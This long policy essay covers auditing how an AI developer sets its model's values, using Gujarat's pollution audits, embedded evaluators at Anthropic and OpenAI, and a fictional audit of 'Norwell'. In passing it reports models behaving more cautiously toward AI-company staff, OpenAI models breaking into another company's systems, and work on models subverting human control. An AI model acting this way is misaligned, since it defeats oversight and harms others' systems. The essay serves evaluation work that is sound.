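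2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

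The colleges also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported soot and dust levels within the legal limit at 93% of these factories, and between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73%. The back-checks found 19% of the factories in that range and 59% over the limit. Auditors had apparently invented figures low enough to pass but not low enough to attract attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a factory as compliant.

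Under the new system, false readings of this kind were 80% less likely, which left about five in every hundred. Some auditors clearly still invented numbers, because too many soot readings fell just under the limit. Some firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. When the researchers compared each of these firms with itself, they still found more truthful reporting under the new system. This largely rules out the possibility that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms.

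About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The dirtiest factories cut their pollution most. They also had the most to fear from an honest report, because the board reserves its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories.

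The new system did not make factories more likely to submit an audit. In each of the two years, about 30% of the factories under it failed to submit one, a share not significantly different from that under the old system. Some had closed or were not actually eligible, but others risked a penalty.

Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as one package, so their experiment can't show how much each part contributed or whether any would work alone. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If a factory can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable despite the back-checks. A lottery does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the samples, and without back-checks, even a well-paid auditor could take bribes. Reporting improved further when accuracy pay began in the second year, but the researchers didn't assign that change at random, so the evidence for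 its effect is weaker.

In 2015 Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. It is less clear whether the central pool, the back-checks and the pay for accuracy survived, and nobody seems to have published a similar test of the statewide scheme. The 80% figure comes from a two-year trial in which the researchers raised the money for the pool, and a regulator that copies only the random assignment shouldn't expect the same result.

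### Audits compared with public participation

Many value safeguards rely on the public instead of professional auditors. Benjamin Olken compared the two approaches in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), an experiment in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In some villages, officials learned before work began that government auditors would definitely check the project. In the others, the chance of an audit was about 4%. Separately, Olken's team tried to involve more villagers by handing out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money and, in some villages, anonymous comment forms.

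Olken measured the theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much rock, sand and gravel they contained, and interviewers asked about local prices and wages. Olken then compared the resulting cost estimates with what the villages claimed to have spent.

Making audits certain reduced the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points, from more than a quarter. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but made little difference to the total amount missing. They reduced the theft of wages, since a worker knows whether he got his pay, but not the theft of materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the cost. The comment forms worked better when schools gave them out than when village officials did.

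Norwell's respondents are in a similar position. If the company published the answers under code numbers, someone who had voted against the change could discover that Norwell had recorded her as a supporter, and complain. She couldn't discover that the assistant had persuaded 200 strangers, and she would have little reason to try. Olken's result concerns relying on the public to monitor, so it is no argument against asking people what they value. But a large consultation doesn't prove that anyone was checking the developer.

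Even when an audit was certain, nearly a fifth of the money went missing. One reason Olken gives is that the auditors mostly found paperwork faults, such as missing receipts, which seldom justified punishment. Officials in audited villages also gave more of the project's jobs to their relatives, a practice the auditors were less likely to object to.

### How large a penalty has to be

A certain audit deters little if the auditor can profit from a false report. Suppose a false report on Norwell would earn her $2 million, mostly in repeat business, and that she faces a penalty only if a back-check exposes her. Lying is a bad bet when

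chance of a back-check × penalty > gain from the false report.

The penalty must exceed $10 million if the chance of a back-check is 20%, and $40 million if the chance is 5%. These figures assume that back-checks expose every false report they examine. If they expose only half, the minimum penalties double to $20 million and $80 million.

Few auditors could pay an $80 million penalty. A regulator could ban the auditor instead, but a ban costs her only the profit she would have made from future audits. It may be easier to reduce what she gains from being lenient. If a lottery picks the auditor and a central pool pays her, leniency can't earn her repeat business, and the main gain left is a possible bribe. If a bribe were worth $200,000 to her, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough to deter her at a 20% chance of being caught.

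Back-checks can also condemn an honest auditor by mistake. Suppose they expose half of false reports but also wrongly reject one in ten true ones. The auditor now runs some risk whatever she does, so only the difference between the two rates deters her from lying:

0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) × penalty > $2 million.

The penalty must exceed $25 million, and at that level an honest auditor would lose an average of 0.2 × 0.1 × $25 million, or $500,000, per audit. She would have to charge at least that much extra or find other work. Without accurate back-checks, heavy penalties may therefore drive out the careful auditors first.

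The formal incentives in Gujarat were too weak to meet the condition by themselves. The researchers estimated that doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. The accuracy bonus was worth at most 17,500 rupees an audit, and there was no bonus in the first year. Auditors presumably also feared losing their certificates or future assignments. Some may just have been willing to do the job properly once somebody paid them enough.

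### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

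In all these cases the developer chose its assessors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also has to approve each person Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

Payment arrangements vary more. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its six-week pilot, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment for an eleven-week assessment at Anthropic but used free access to Anthropic's models.

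Anthropic pays Accenture, the consulting firm, to evaluate its models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, and acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, and Anthropic itself says that pooled or government funding would be better. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *Outsider Oversight* that some people would call a hired consultant a third-party auditor, while others would say this is not external oversight. They advise looking at the arrangements for selection, pay, access and publication instead of the label.

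An unpaid assessor can still benefit from writing a lenient report. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, METR has too few staff, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given them. METR itself discloses the social ties. For an organisation like this, the benefits of leniency would be continued access and good relations with friends, which are hard to include in the deterrence calculation but may matter as much as a fee.

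METR's conduct so far counts against the bleakest version of this criticism. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An assessor interested only in keeping its access would have been vaguer. Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost a major product over either finding, though, and an assessor's independence is easier to judge when a bad report would have serious consequences.

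Anthropic's right to remove material from reports has changed quickly. The terms of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* let Anthropic block the whole review, although it removed nothing. Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports under the new arrangement. It can still require the removal of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

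That right can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much faster Anthropic's research is progressing, and reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could help its competitors, which is believable given the subject. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms, so readers know that evidence was removed but have to take METR's word for what it was.

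OpenAI's restrictions go further. The company can ask assessors to remove confidential information or delay publication, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is better than withholding them from everyone, but the committee is part of the organisation under assessment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

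One of Apollo Research's terms would be a particular problem in an audit of values. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule protects readers from office gossip. But suppose an engineer at Norwell told the auditor that the head of product had decided the assisted dying question in January, before the survey. There might be no email to prove it, and Norwell would have good reason not to confirm it. Under Apollo's terms, the auditor could report only that Norwell had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited her conclusions.

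None of the published scopes covers how a developer decides what its AI should value. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four months of work by six people on whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Transluce comes closest to the opinion loop, because it will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect manipulation. But an assistant could shift people's opinions through honest answers, which a test for manipulation would not flag. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can follow the decisions behind how it builds its models, so METR and Anthropic could extend their arrangement to cover value-setting.

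| | Gujarat's trial | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | A lottery | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who pays? | A central pool | No payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment | Anthropic | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing |
| Who repeats the work? | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | No regular back-check | No regular back-check | No regular back-check, though some topics overlap |
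| Who can cut or delay the report? | The factory had no such right | Anthropic can require some cuts | More limited rights to publish than METR's | OpenAI can ask for cuts and delays |
| Is value-setting in scope? | Not applicable | Not named | Not named | Not named |

The overlap at OpenAI could be useful. Apollo Research and METR will both look for misbehaviour that arises during training, so if one reports a serious problem in a run where the other reported none, readers will want to know why.

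### What would not carry over to AI values

A regulator could try to impose the Gujarat package on developers, but the lottery would be weaker. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second. Perhaps five organisations could audit Norwell competently. If two of them had worked for Norwell in the past year and a third employed several of its former engineers, the lottery could only choose between the remaining two, and Norwell could befriend both. The auditors would also meet the same few developers repeatedly, so a reputation for leniency could still bring them invitations, early access and job offers, even if it brought no fees. Training more auditors would help, but it will take years.

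Back-checks face a worse problem, because no equipment can measure whether a respondent got her opinion on assisted dying from an AI. The engineering colleges measured the same pollutants as the auditors, with the same equipment and usually at the same outlet. Two careful auditors could examine Norwell's survey and honestly disagree. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the science of AI evaluation and the evaluators' independence, even though evaluators in that field can at least run the model again.

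Without an instrument, a bonus for accuracy rewards an auditor for saying what she expects other auditors to say. Suppose Norwell's auditor suspects that the assistant produced the 54%, but thinks there is a 70% chance that a second auditor will miss the problem and approve the record. She would then have a 30% chance of the bonus if she reported her suspicion and a 70% chance if she kept quiet.

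The regulator could limit the bonus to facts that someone can measure twice, such as when a training run began, how many people answered the survey, and how often the assistant takes a side. But this would give auditors good reason to neglect the question of influence, much as an office scored on its paperwork neglects everything else. A flat fee, with a ban for proven dishonesty, is probably safer for the parts of the audit that depend on judgement.

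Duflo and colleagues mention a substitute for back-checks that suits AI values better. The economist David Rahman proposed that employers of monitors should sometimes, at random, change what is being monitored and check whether the monitor reports the change. Norwell's regulator could ask the survey firm to add 40 duplicate respondents to the auditor's copy of the data, or to alter the answers so that heavy users appear to have shifted by exactly ten points since an earlier survey. Because the regulator would know about the planted fault, it could tell that an auditor who reported nothing had been careless or dishonest. The auditor also couldn't safely hide a real fault, since it might be a planted one.

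This works only if Norwell doesn't know which faults the regulator planted, because otherwise it could tell her which ones to report. The regulator would also have to correct the data before anyone used them. And the method tests whether she finds and reports a shift, not whether she is right about its cause, so it can't replace a second opinion on the cause, which is the hardest question.

Honest reports might also achieve less than they did in Gujarat. The factories cut their pollution because the board could close them or turn off their electricity once it had reliable figures. No regulator has comparable powers over a developer whose AI has shaped the opinions it is then trained on. The European Commission can fine a company for poor documentation, but Norwell could avoid such a fine by documenting the flawed consultation accurately.

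The central pool would be easiest to apply to AI audits, because it needs neither many auditors nor a way to measure influence. A regulator could charge every developer a levy based on its revenue and use the money to pay auditors enough to cover telephone calls to respondents. Norwell would still pay for its audit, but it couldn't reduce its payment if it disliked the report.

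## A worked audit of one change to an AI's values

Suppose a regulator sets up that central pool and uses it to pay for 120 auditor-days on Norwell's assisted dying change, enough for three people to work for eight weeks. That is far more than one METR employee's three weeks at Anthropic, and far less than Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which comes to roughly 500 auditor-days. Norwell and the findings of its audit are fictional, but the published proposals the auditor consults are real.

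### How much assurance 120 days can buy

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. They say their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors rely on | What they can still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of the model, and largely the company's word | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
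| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, interviews, and tests they repeat themselves | Faults in areas they didn't sample; hidden training runs; skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Access to any system, decision or employee, with constant monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections and several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

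In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They wrote the levels for safety and security, but the opinion loop could probably fall under one of their risk categories, harmful social effects such as addiction to AI.

Norwell's auditor aims for a level 2 audit of this one change. She could instead have done a level 1 audit of all 12 changes on contested moral questions, but ten days each would be enough only to read the paperwork. Because she audits only one change, she learns almost nothing about the other 11.

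### Claim and scope: 20 days

Norwell says that "the change reflects public views". "Public" could mean the respondents, the assistant's users or every adult in the country. "Reflects" could mean that the survey led to the change or only that its results agree with the change. Norwell could therefore defend the claim against nearly any finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' claims. To do that here, the auditor first has to turn the claim into statements that could be false.

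| Statement | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. The survey and approval happened as the log says, before training began | The survey firm's data show no majority, or training began before the approval on 3 March |
| 2. The log includes every decision that changed what the assistant says about assisted dying | One missing decision |
| 3. The majority does not depend on the assistant's influence | The assistant shifted heavy users by at least 10 points, enough to remove the majority |
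| 4. The assistant takes a side only where the new guidance tells it to | It takes a side in more than 10% of test conversations outside the guidance |

She gives the regulator this table before she sees any data. Brundage and colleagues recommend this practice, which scientists call pre-registration, because it stops people from choosing their criteria to fit the results. The 10% limit in statement 4 is somewhat arbitrary. But if she set it after finding 12%, Norwell would argue that 15% had always been the sensible limit, and after eight weeks in its offices she might agree.

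She can measure the difference between heavy users and similar people to within about three points. So she knows in advance that any estimate between 7 and 13 points will leave statement 3 unresolved, and she writes that down too.

She rejects a fifth statement, that the survey decided the matter. Norwell never recorded which result would have made it drop the change, so only an email in which someone carelessly admitted otherwise could now prove the statement false.

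### Records: 30 days

She checks every document behind this change against an outside source. She chose this over sampling the whole log because a random sample might not include this change.

The log is accurate, so Statement 1 holds. The survey firm's own data contain 5,000 responses, 2,700 of them in favour. The auditor telephones 60 respondents, and all 48 who answer remember the survey and can explain their view. Training began on 10 March, a week after the reviewer signed.

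Then she works in the other direction, from the computing bills to the log, and finds a training run on 22 April that isn't in the log. She decides to interview eight engineers, whom she picks from the staff list herself, rather than ask Norwell for more documents. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, says that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving her none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

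The sixth engineer's explanation of the April run shows that Statement 2 is false. The people rating the assistant's answers kept asking who counted as "terminally ill", for instance whether the phrase covered someone with motor neurone disease who might live for years. A team leader changed it to "seriously ill" in the raters' instructions and trained the assistant again. Everyone involved thought of the change as a clarification, so nobody logged it.

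She might not have heard this under the terms of Apollo Research's pilot. NPR reports that Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any OpenAI employee who contacts them but isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but an engineer with something awkward to say may not want the company to arrange the meeting.

### Purpose: 30 days

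The reviewer had certified that the assistant did not produce the majority. When the auditor asks how she knew, she says she read the survey firm's report, which never mentions the assistant. The log correctly records that she signed the certificate on 3 March, but she had no evidence for the claim she certified.

The auditor rejects a randomised trial because it would take six months and start too late to measure any influence that occurred before the survey. Instead she compares heavy users with other people of the same age, education and religion. The survey didn't ask about religion, so the firm has to go back to the respondents, which uses up most of the 30 days. About 4,000 reply.

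Among otherwise similar people, the 13-point gap between heavy users and everyone else shrinks to eight points, with a margin of error of three. If the assistant caused all of the eight-point gap, 160 of the 2,700 supporters hold their view because of the assistant, and support would have been 50.8% without its influence. If the gap is 11 points, the top of the margin of error, support would have been 49.6%.

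Statement 3 is therefore unresolved. Under the best estimate, a majority of respondents are still in favour, but that majority is too small to show that most of the wider public agrees. Differences that nobody asked about could also make the true influence larger or smaller.

### Undisclosed tests: 25 days

For statement 4 she writes 60 conversations and runs each one ten times on the June release through ordinary accounts. She declines Norwell's offer of an auditor's account and its own test questions, partly because engineers could watch the account and partly because the assistant might behave differently with an auditor. Krywko reports that when researchers at Transluce varied who a model seemed to be talking to, its behaviour changed. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI companies more cautiously.

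| Type of conversation | June release takes the new side | Does the guidance allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| User asks its view on assisted dying for terminally ill adults | 188 of 200 | Yes |
| User discusses a dying relative without asking its view | 14 of 200 | No |
| User asks its view on people who are seriously ill but not dying | 142 of 200 | No |

Across the two types that the guidance doesn't cover, the assistant took a side in 39% of conversations, so statement 4 is false. Nearly all of these cases concern people who are not dying, a group the survey had no questions about. The assistant usually took a side in 15 of the 20 conversations of that type, so a few odd questions don't explain the result.

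To find out why, she asks for the version Norwell saved just before the April run. Across 200 conversations, that version takes a side on people who are not dying in only 18. The April run therefore caused most of the problem. The new instructions to raters are the likely reason, though she can't rule out something else in the same run.

Her conversations are still based on guesses about how people raise the subject. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to say which claim each test was built to check and how they know the result is valid. It covers what models can do and how well their safeguards hold, but leaves open how outsiders should test what a model tends to do, which is what she needs to know.

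### Publication and follow-up: 15 days

As soon as she has confirmed the answers about people who are not dying, she tells Norwell about them, because somebody with a long illness may be asking the assistant questions that day. Norwell then has ten working days to correct factual errors in her draft.

Norwell asks her to hold the report until it has retrained the assistant. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's principles for outside assessors also include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but nobody can exploit this fault. An open-ended delay would also let Norwell choose the publication date, so she refuses.

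*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving developers only a narrow right to remove sensitive information, and having the evaluator state whether the cuts affect her conclusions. It also recommends that the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt. The auditor accepts both terms. She sets aside five days to test the retrained assistant with new conversations rather than spend them on a longer report.

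Her published opinion reads:

> We examined one change to Norwell's assistant, on assisted dying, and tested the June release. Norwell's records of its survey and approval are accurate, but they omit an April decision, made without consulting the public, that extended the change to people who are seriously ill but not dying. The assistant took a side on such cases in 71% of our tests, which Norwell's guidance does not allow. In the survey, 54% of respondents supported the original change. We cannot say whether a majority would have supported it without the assistant's influence. Norwell's reviewer certified that the assistant had no influence, but had no evidence for this. Our estimate of that influence assumes that heavy users would otherwise have agreed with people of the same age, education and religion, and a fifth of respondents did not tell us their religion. We would not have detected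 training on computers missing from the bills we saw. We did not examine Norwell's other changes. This opinion lapses when Norwell replaces the June release.

The last paragraph of the opinion follows two of the published proposals. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind safety tests, and an auditor can reasonably hold herself to the same rule. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire when the facts they depend on change. The auditor also keeps working papers detailed enough for another auditor to do a back-check.

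### The same facts on a checklist

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe a quicker kind of audit in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, based on their experience with New York's hiring law. The auditor starts from a public list of criteria that she can clearly mark as met or not met. The company does its own tests and submits the evidence, and the auditor judges whether it is true and sufficient. For the hiring law, the criteria include having somebody accountable for bias, defining that person's duties and showing that the person carried them out.

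A hurried auditor could adapt such a list for Norwell and finish in about ten days.

| Criterion | Evidence from Norwell | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Norwell consulted the public before training | Survey report from February | Met |
| A named reviewer has written duties | Job description | Met |
| The reviewer carried them out | Certificate signed on 3 March | Met |
| Norwell considered the assistant's influence | Completed section of the form | Met |
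| The assistant follows the new guidance | Norwell's tests on terminally ill adults, 94% correct | Met |

Norwell would get a clean report without lying, because the April decision isn't in the file and none of Norwell's tests cover people who aren't dying.

Lam and colleagues would expect more than this. Their method includes interviews and a separate stage for verifying evidence, and a careful auditor using it might well have asked the reviewer how she knew. They prefer that the company run the tests, because an auditor may be too close to her own tests to judge their quality. This is a fair worry, but at Norwell that arrangement would have let the company choose the questions. They also want every audit to end in a clear outcome, such as a pass or a fail, so that readers can act on it. The longer audit gives four answers and no grade, which is more accurate but harder for a busy official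 to use.

### With half the budget

If the regulator could pay for only 60 days, the auditor would protect the time for the tests and almost entirely cut the follow-up with respondents about religion. Halving every step would leave 15 days for the follow-up, which is too few to teach her much more than a recount without the heavy users, and the recount takes an afternoon.

| Step | Full budget | Half budget | What she no longer knows |
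|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and scope | 20 days | 12 days | Little, since statement 3 needs less preparation |
| Records | 30 days | 18 days | Whether the respondents exist and answered for themselves |
| Purpose | 30 days | 2 days | How much of the heavy users' extra support age, education and religion explain |
| Undisclosed tests | 25 days | 20 days | Whether the April run caused the broader behaviour |
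| Publication and follow-up | 15 days | 8 days | Whether Norwell fixed it |

The smaller budget also leaves no room for unexpected work. When METR and Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, they spent six days on site instead of the planned two, according to Charnock and colleagues, and the AI tools used to analyse the evidence cost about $400,000.

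Dropping this question is uncomfortable because the safeguard exists to answer it. She is dropping it because the tests can find a fault that is affecting users now, while she knew from the start that 30 days of work on influence might settle nothing. She would have to state in her opinion that the majority depends on heavy users and that nobody has checked why, since readers might otherwise take her silence as approval.

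## Reviewing the audit itself and deciding whether to keep it

Suppose the regulator likes the audit of Norwell's assisted dying change so much that it orders one for every contested change, 12 a year, without raising the budget. Each audit now gets ten auditor-days instead of 120. After five years the regulator has 60 reports, and 57 are clean. This could be because Norwell has become very careful or because the audit has become a ritual. The regulator has its own reasons for believing that its programme works, so it should ask an outside evaluator to find out which explanation is right.

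### Four signs of ritual

The clearest sign of ritual compliance is that audit findings never change a decision. Norwell has thanked its auditors for every recommendation, but it has never withdrawn a change, retrained the assistant or repeated a survey because of one. An innocent explanation is that staff fix the faults before the auditors arrive. In that case the evaluator should find traces of those fixes, such as proposals that staff dropped or a survey they restarted because the first one had recruited people through the app.

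He could also have the regulator choose six of next year's 12 changes by lot and tell Norwell in advance that it will audit those six. A second team would then check all 12. If the six unaudited changes are clearly worse, the audits are deterring faults. With only six changes in each group, though, a small difference wouldn't show.

Another sign of ritual compliance is that reports converge on the same wording. This can be innocent, since standard wording makes reports easier to compare. To check whether the reports still contain details specific to each change, the evaluator can remove the names, dates and subjects from last year's 12 reports and ask an engineer who worked on the changes to match each report to its change. Guessing would get one right on average, and four or more only about 2% of the time. If she matches only one, the auditors could have written the reports without visiting,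 whereas ten matches would mean they recorded something specific about each change.

Back-checks may also contradict clean reports. One possible reason is that Norwell retrained the assistant between the two visits. The evaluator can rule this out by repeating the second team's tests on the saved version that the first team examined. Another is that two careful auditors judged the same evidence differently. That is likely when they disagree about where heavy users got their opinions, but not when a clean report missed a training run that appears in the computing bills. The evaluator should also have some critical reports back-checked. If the regulator back-checks only clean reports, every disagreement will make the auditors look too lenient, even if they are too harsh just as often.

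Finally, staff may be unable to say what a record is for. This can be harmless, since a payroll clerk can file a tax form correctly without knowing any tax law. The evaluator should therefore ask who last used the record and what they did as a result. If nobody has used it, the record is probably a ritual, even if everyone at Norwell can recite its purpose.

### The case for tolerating imperfect paperwork

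An organization may come to follow a procedure it first adopted only for show. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formal budgeting procedure under outside pressure. Officials who disliked the procedure kept dividing up the money by their own judgement, but to keep up appearances, the agency hired people trained in the new methods. These people believed in the procedure, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to follow it.

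A study of one agency can show that this happens and suggest how, but it can't show how often. Norwell's values assurance office might similarly hire two survey researchers to make its files look respectable, and discover a few years later that they refuse to approve a survey that recruits through the app. But new staff could also come to value the records for their own sake, as in Power's audit-trail model. The agency Tilcsik studied also closed only the gap between policy and practice, not the one between means and ends.

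Another reason for tolerance, which Haack and Schoeneborn argued in reply to Wijen, is that critics can hold a company to a public promise. *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) similarly argues that differences between what a company says about corporate social responsibility and what it does can stimulate improvement. Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen, who wrote that article, are more cautious in *Talk-action Dynamics* (2021). They point out that a promise is still a promise even if nobody acts on it, and that what happens next depends on many people the speaker doesn't control. Both articles are theoretical, so they give a reason to expect improvement but don't measure it.

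The best statistical evidence comes from human rights treaties. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, analysed government repression worldwide from 1976 to 1999. They argue that many governments ratify treaties as window dressing, because the treaties' monitoring bodies can't enforce them. Ratification didn't reliably improve a government's conduct, and repression sometimes got worse afterwards. But campaigners used the growing legitimacy of human rights to put pressure on governments, which did improve their conduct. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this combination a "paradox of empty promises".

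The benefit seems to depend on people being free to campaign. *Justice Lost!* (2007), a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that human rights law works best in stable or consolidating democracies and in countries with strong civil society activism, and may make no difference to the worst abusers. Companies may respond differently from countries, and a statistical study of this kind can't fully separate a treaty's effect from the circumstances that led a government to sign it. Still, the finding suggests that a regulator shouldn't expect a developer's empty promise to improve matters unless somebody outside can compare it with what the developer does.

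California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and forbids them to make misleading statements about complying with it. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog called the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking this law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, and the Midas Project said the company didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the model's safety report.

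Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about. But the company that wrote the promise also explained what it meant, after a critic had tried to use it. An auditor at Norwell should therefore ask the company to define phrases like "contested moral question" before anyone has a reason to dispute them.

### Making someone responsible for the result

Patience is easier to justify if the regulator can also improve a weak procedure. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (*Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, 2006) investigated which corporate diversity programmes were followed by more women and black people in management. They asked American employers when they had adopted each of seven programmes, and matched the answers to the workforce figures that companies must file with the federal government. The data covered 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002.

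Programmes that made somebody responsible for progress did best. These were full-time diversity staff, committees drawn from different departments, and affirmative action plans, which set goals and put a member of staff in charge of them. After an employer set up a committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by 19%, a black woman by 27% and a black man by 12%. Training managers about bias had no clear effect on the odds for white women or black men, and the odds for black women fell by 7%.

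Training did better in some settings. It was followed by gains for white women where an employer also had a plan, a committee or diversity staff. Among federal contractors, who typically had to put someone in charge of compliance, it was followed by gains for white women and black men, but among other employers it was followed by losses for white and black women.

Kalev and colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between employers can't explain the results. But this wasn't an experiment, and a new chief executive, for example, might have both set up a committee and promoted more women. The researchers tested for such hidden events by looking two and three years before each programme began, and the results held up. The gains were small in absolute terms. A typical committee raised black women's share of management from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the data couldn't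 show whether anyone reached the top jobs.

The study also recorded only whether a committee or post existed, not whether it had any power, so it can't show that responsibility on paper is enough. Norwell's reviewer is officially responsible for checking the assistant's influence, but she only ticks a box. The federal rules for contractors required the officer in charge to have the "authority, resources, support of and access to top management" needed to do the job.

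For Norwell, that could mean a committee of engineers, survey staff and someone who supervises the raters, led by a manager who can stop a training run. The committee would have to explain each year why the gap between heavy users and similar people had grown or shrunk. This would probably do more good than another hour of training on how to complete a provenance record. But the evidence for such committees comes from hiring and promotion, where an employer can count the results. A manager responsible for the assistant's influence would have only disputed estimates, and might try to make them look better without changing the influence itself.

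### How an empty audit can do harm

An empty audit can protect the organisation it examines, which weakens the case for tolerating it as at worst a waste of time. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that a government gains legitimacy by ratifying a human rights treaty, and that other countries then find it harder to pressure it. Guatemala ratified its first such treaty in 1982 and all six of the main ones by 1992, yet its abuses reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. The treaties may not have caused the abuses, but they plainly didn't prevent them. Norwell could similarly answer a journalist's awkward question by pointing to 57 clean reports.

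Empty audits also take auditors away from better ones. Norwell's 60 reports took 600 auditor-days, enough for five audits like the first. Nobody can uncover something like the April training run in ten days, and the regulator can't simply hire more auditors because so few competent ones are available.

An audit may even find real faults and still leave more of them undiscovered than before. Suppose that journalists and academics would find 30% of Norwell's serious faults if there were no official audit. Once clean reports start to appear, fewer of them bother to look, and they find only 10%. The audit itself finds 15%. If the two searches are independent, the share of faults that anyone finds is

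1 − (0.85 × 0.90) = 0.235, or 23.5%.

With these figures, the audit would have to find about 22% of the faults to make up for the searching it discouraged. Nobody seems to have measured how much a clean audit discourages other people from searching, so the true effect could be much smaller. Employers in the diversity study did spend money on weak programmes. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had diversity training, while only 19% had a diversity committee and 11% had full-time diversity staff. This doesn't prove that training crowded out the others, but Kalev and colleagues note that training can be costly, whereas a committee needs no extra staff or expensive consultants.

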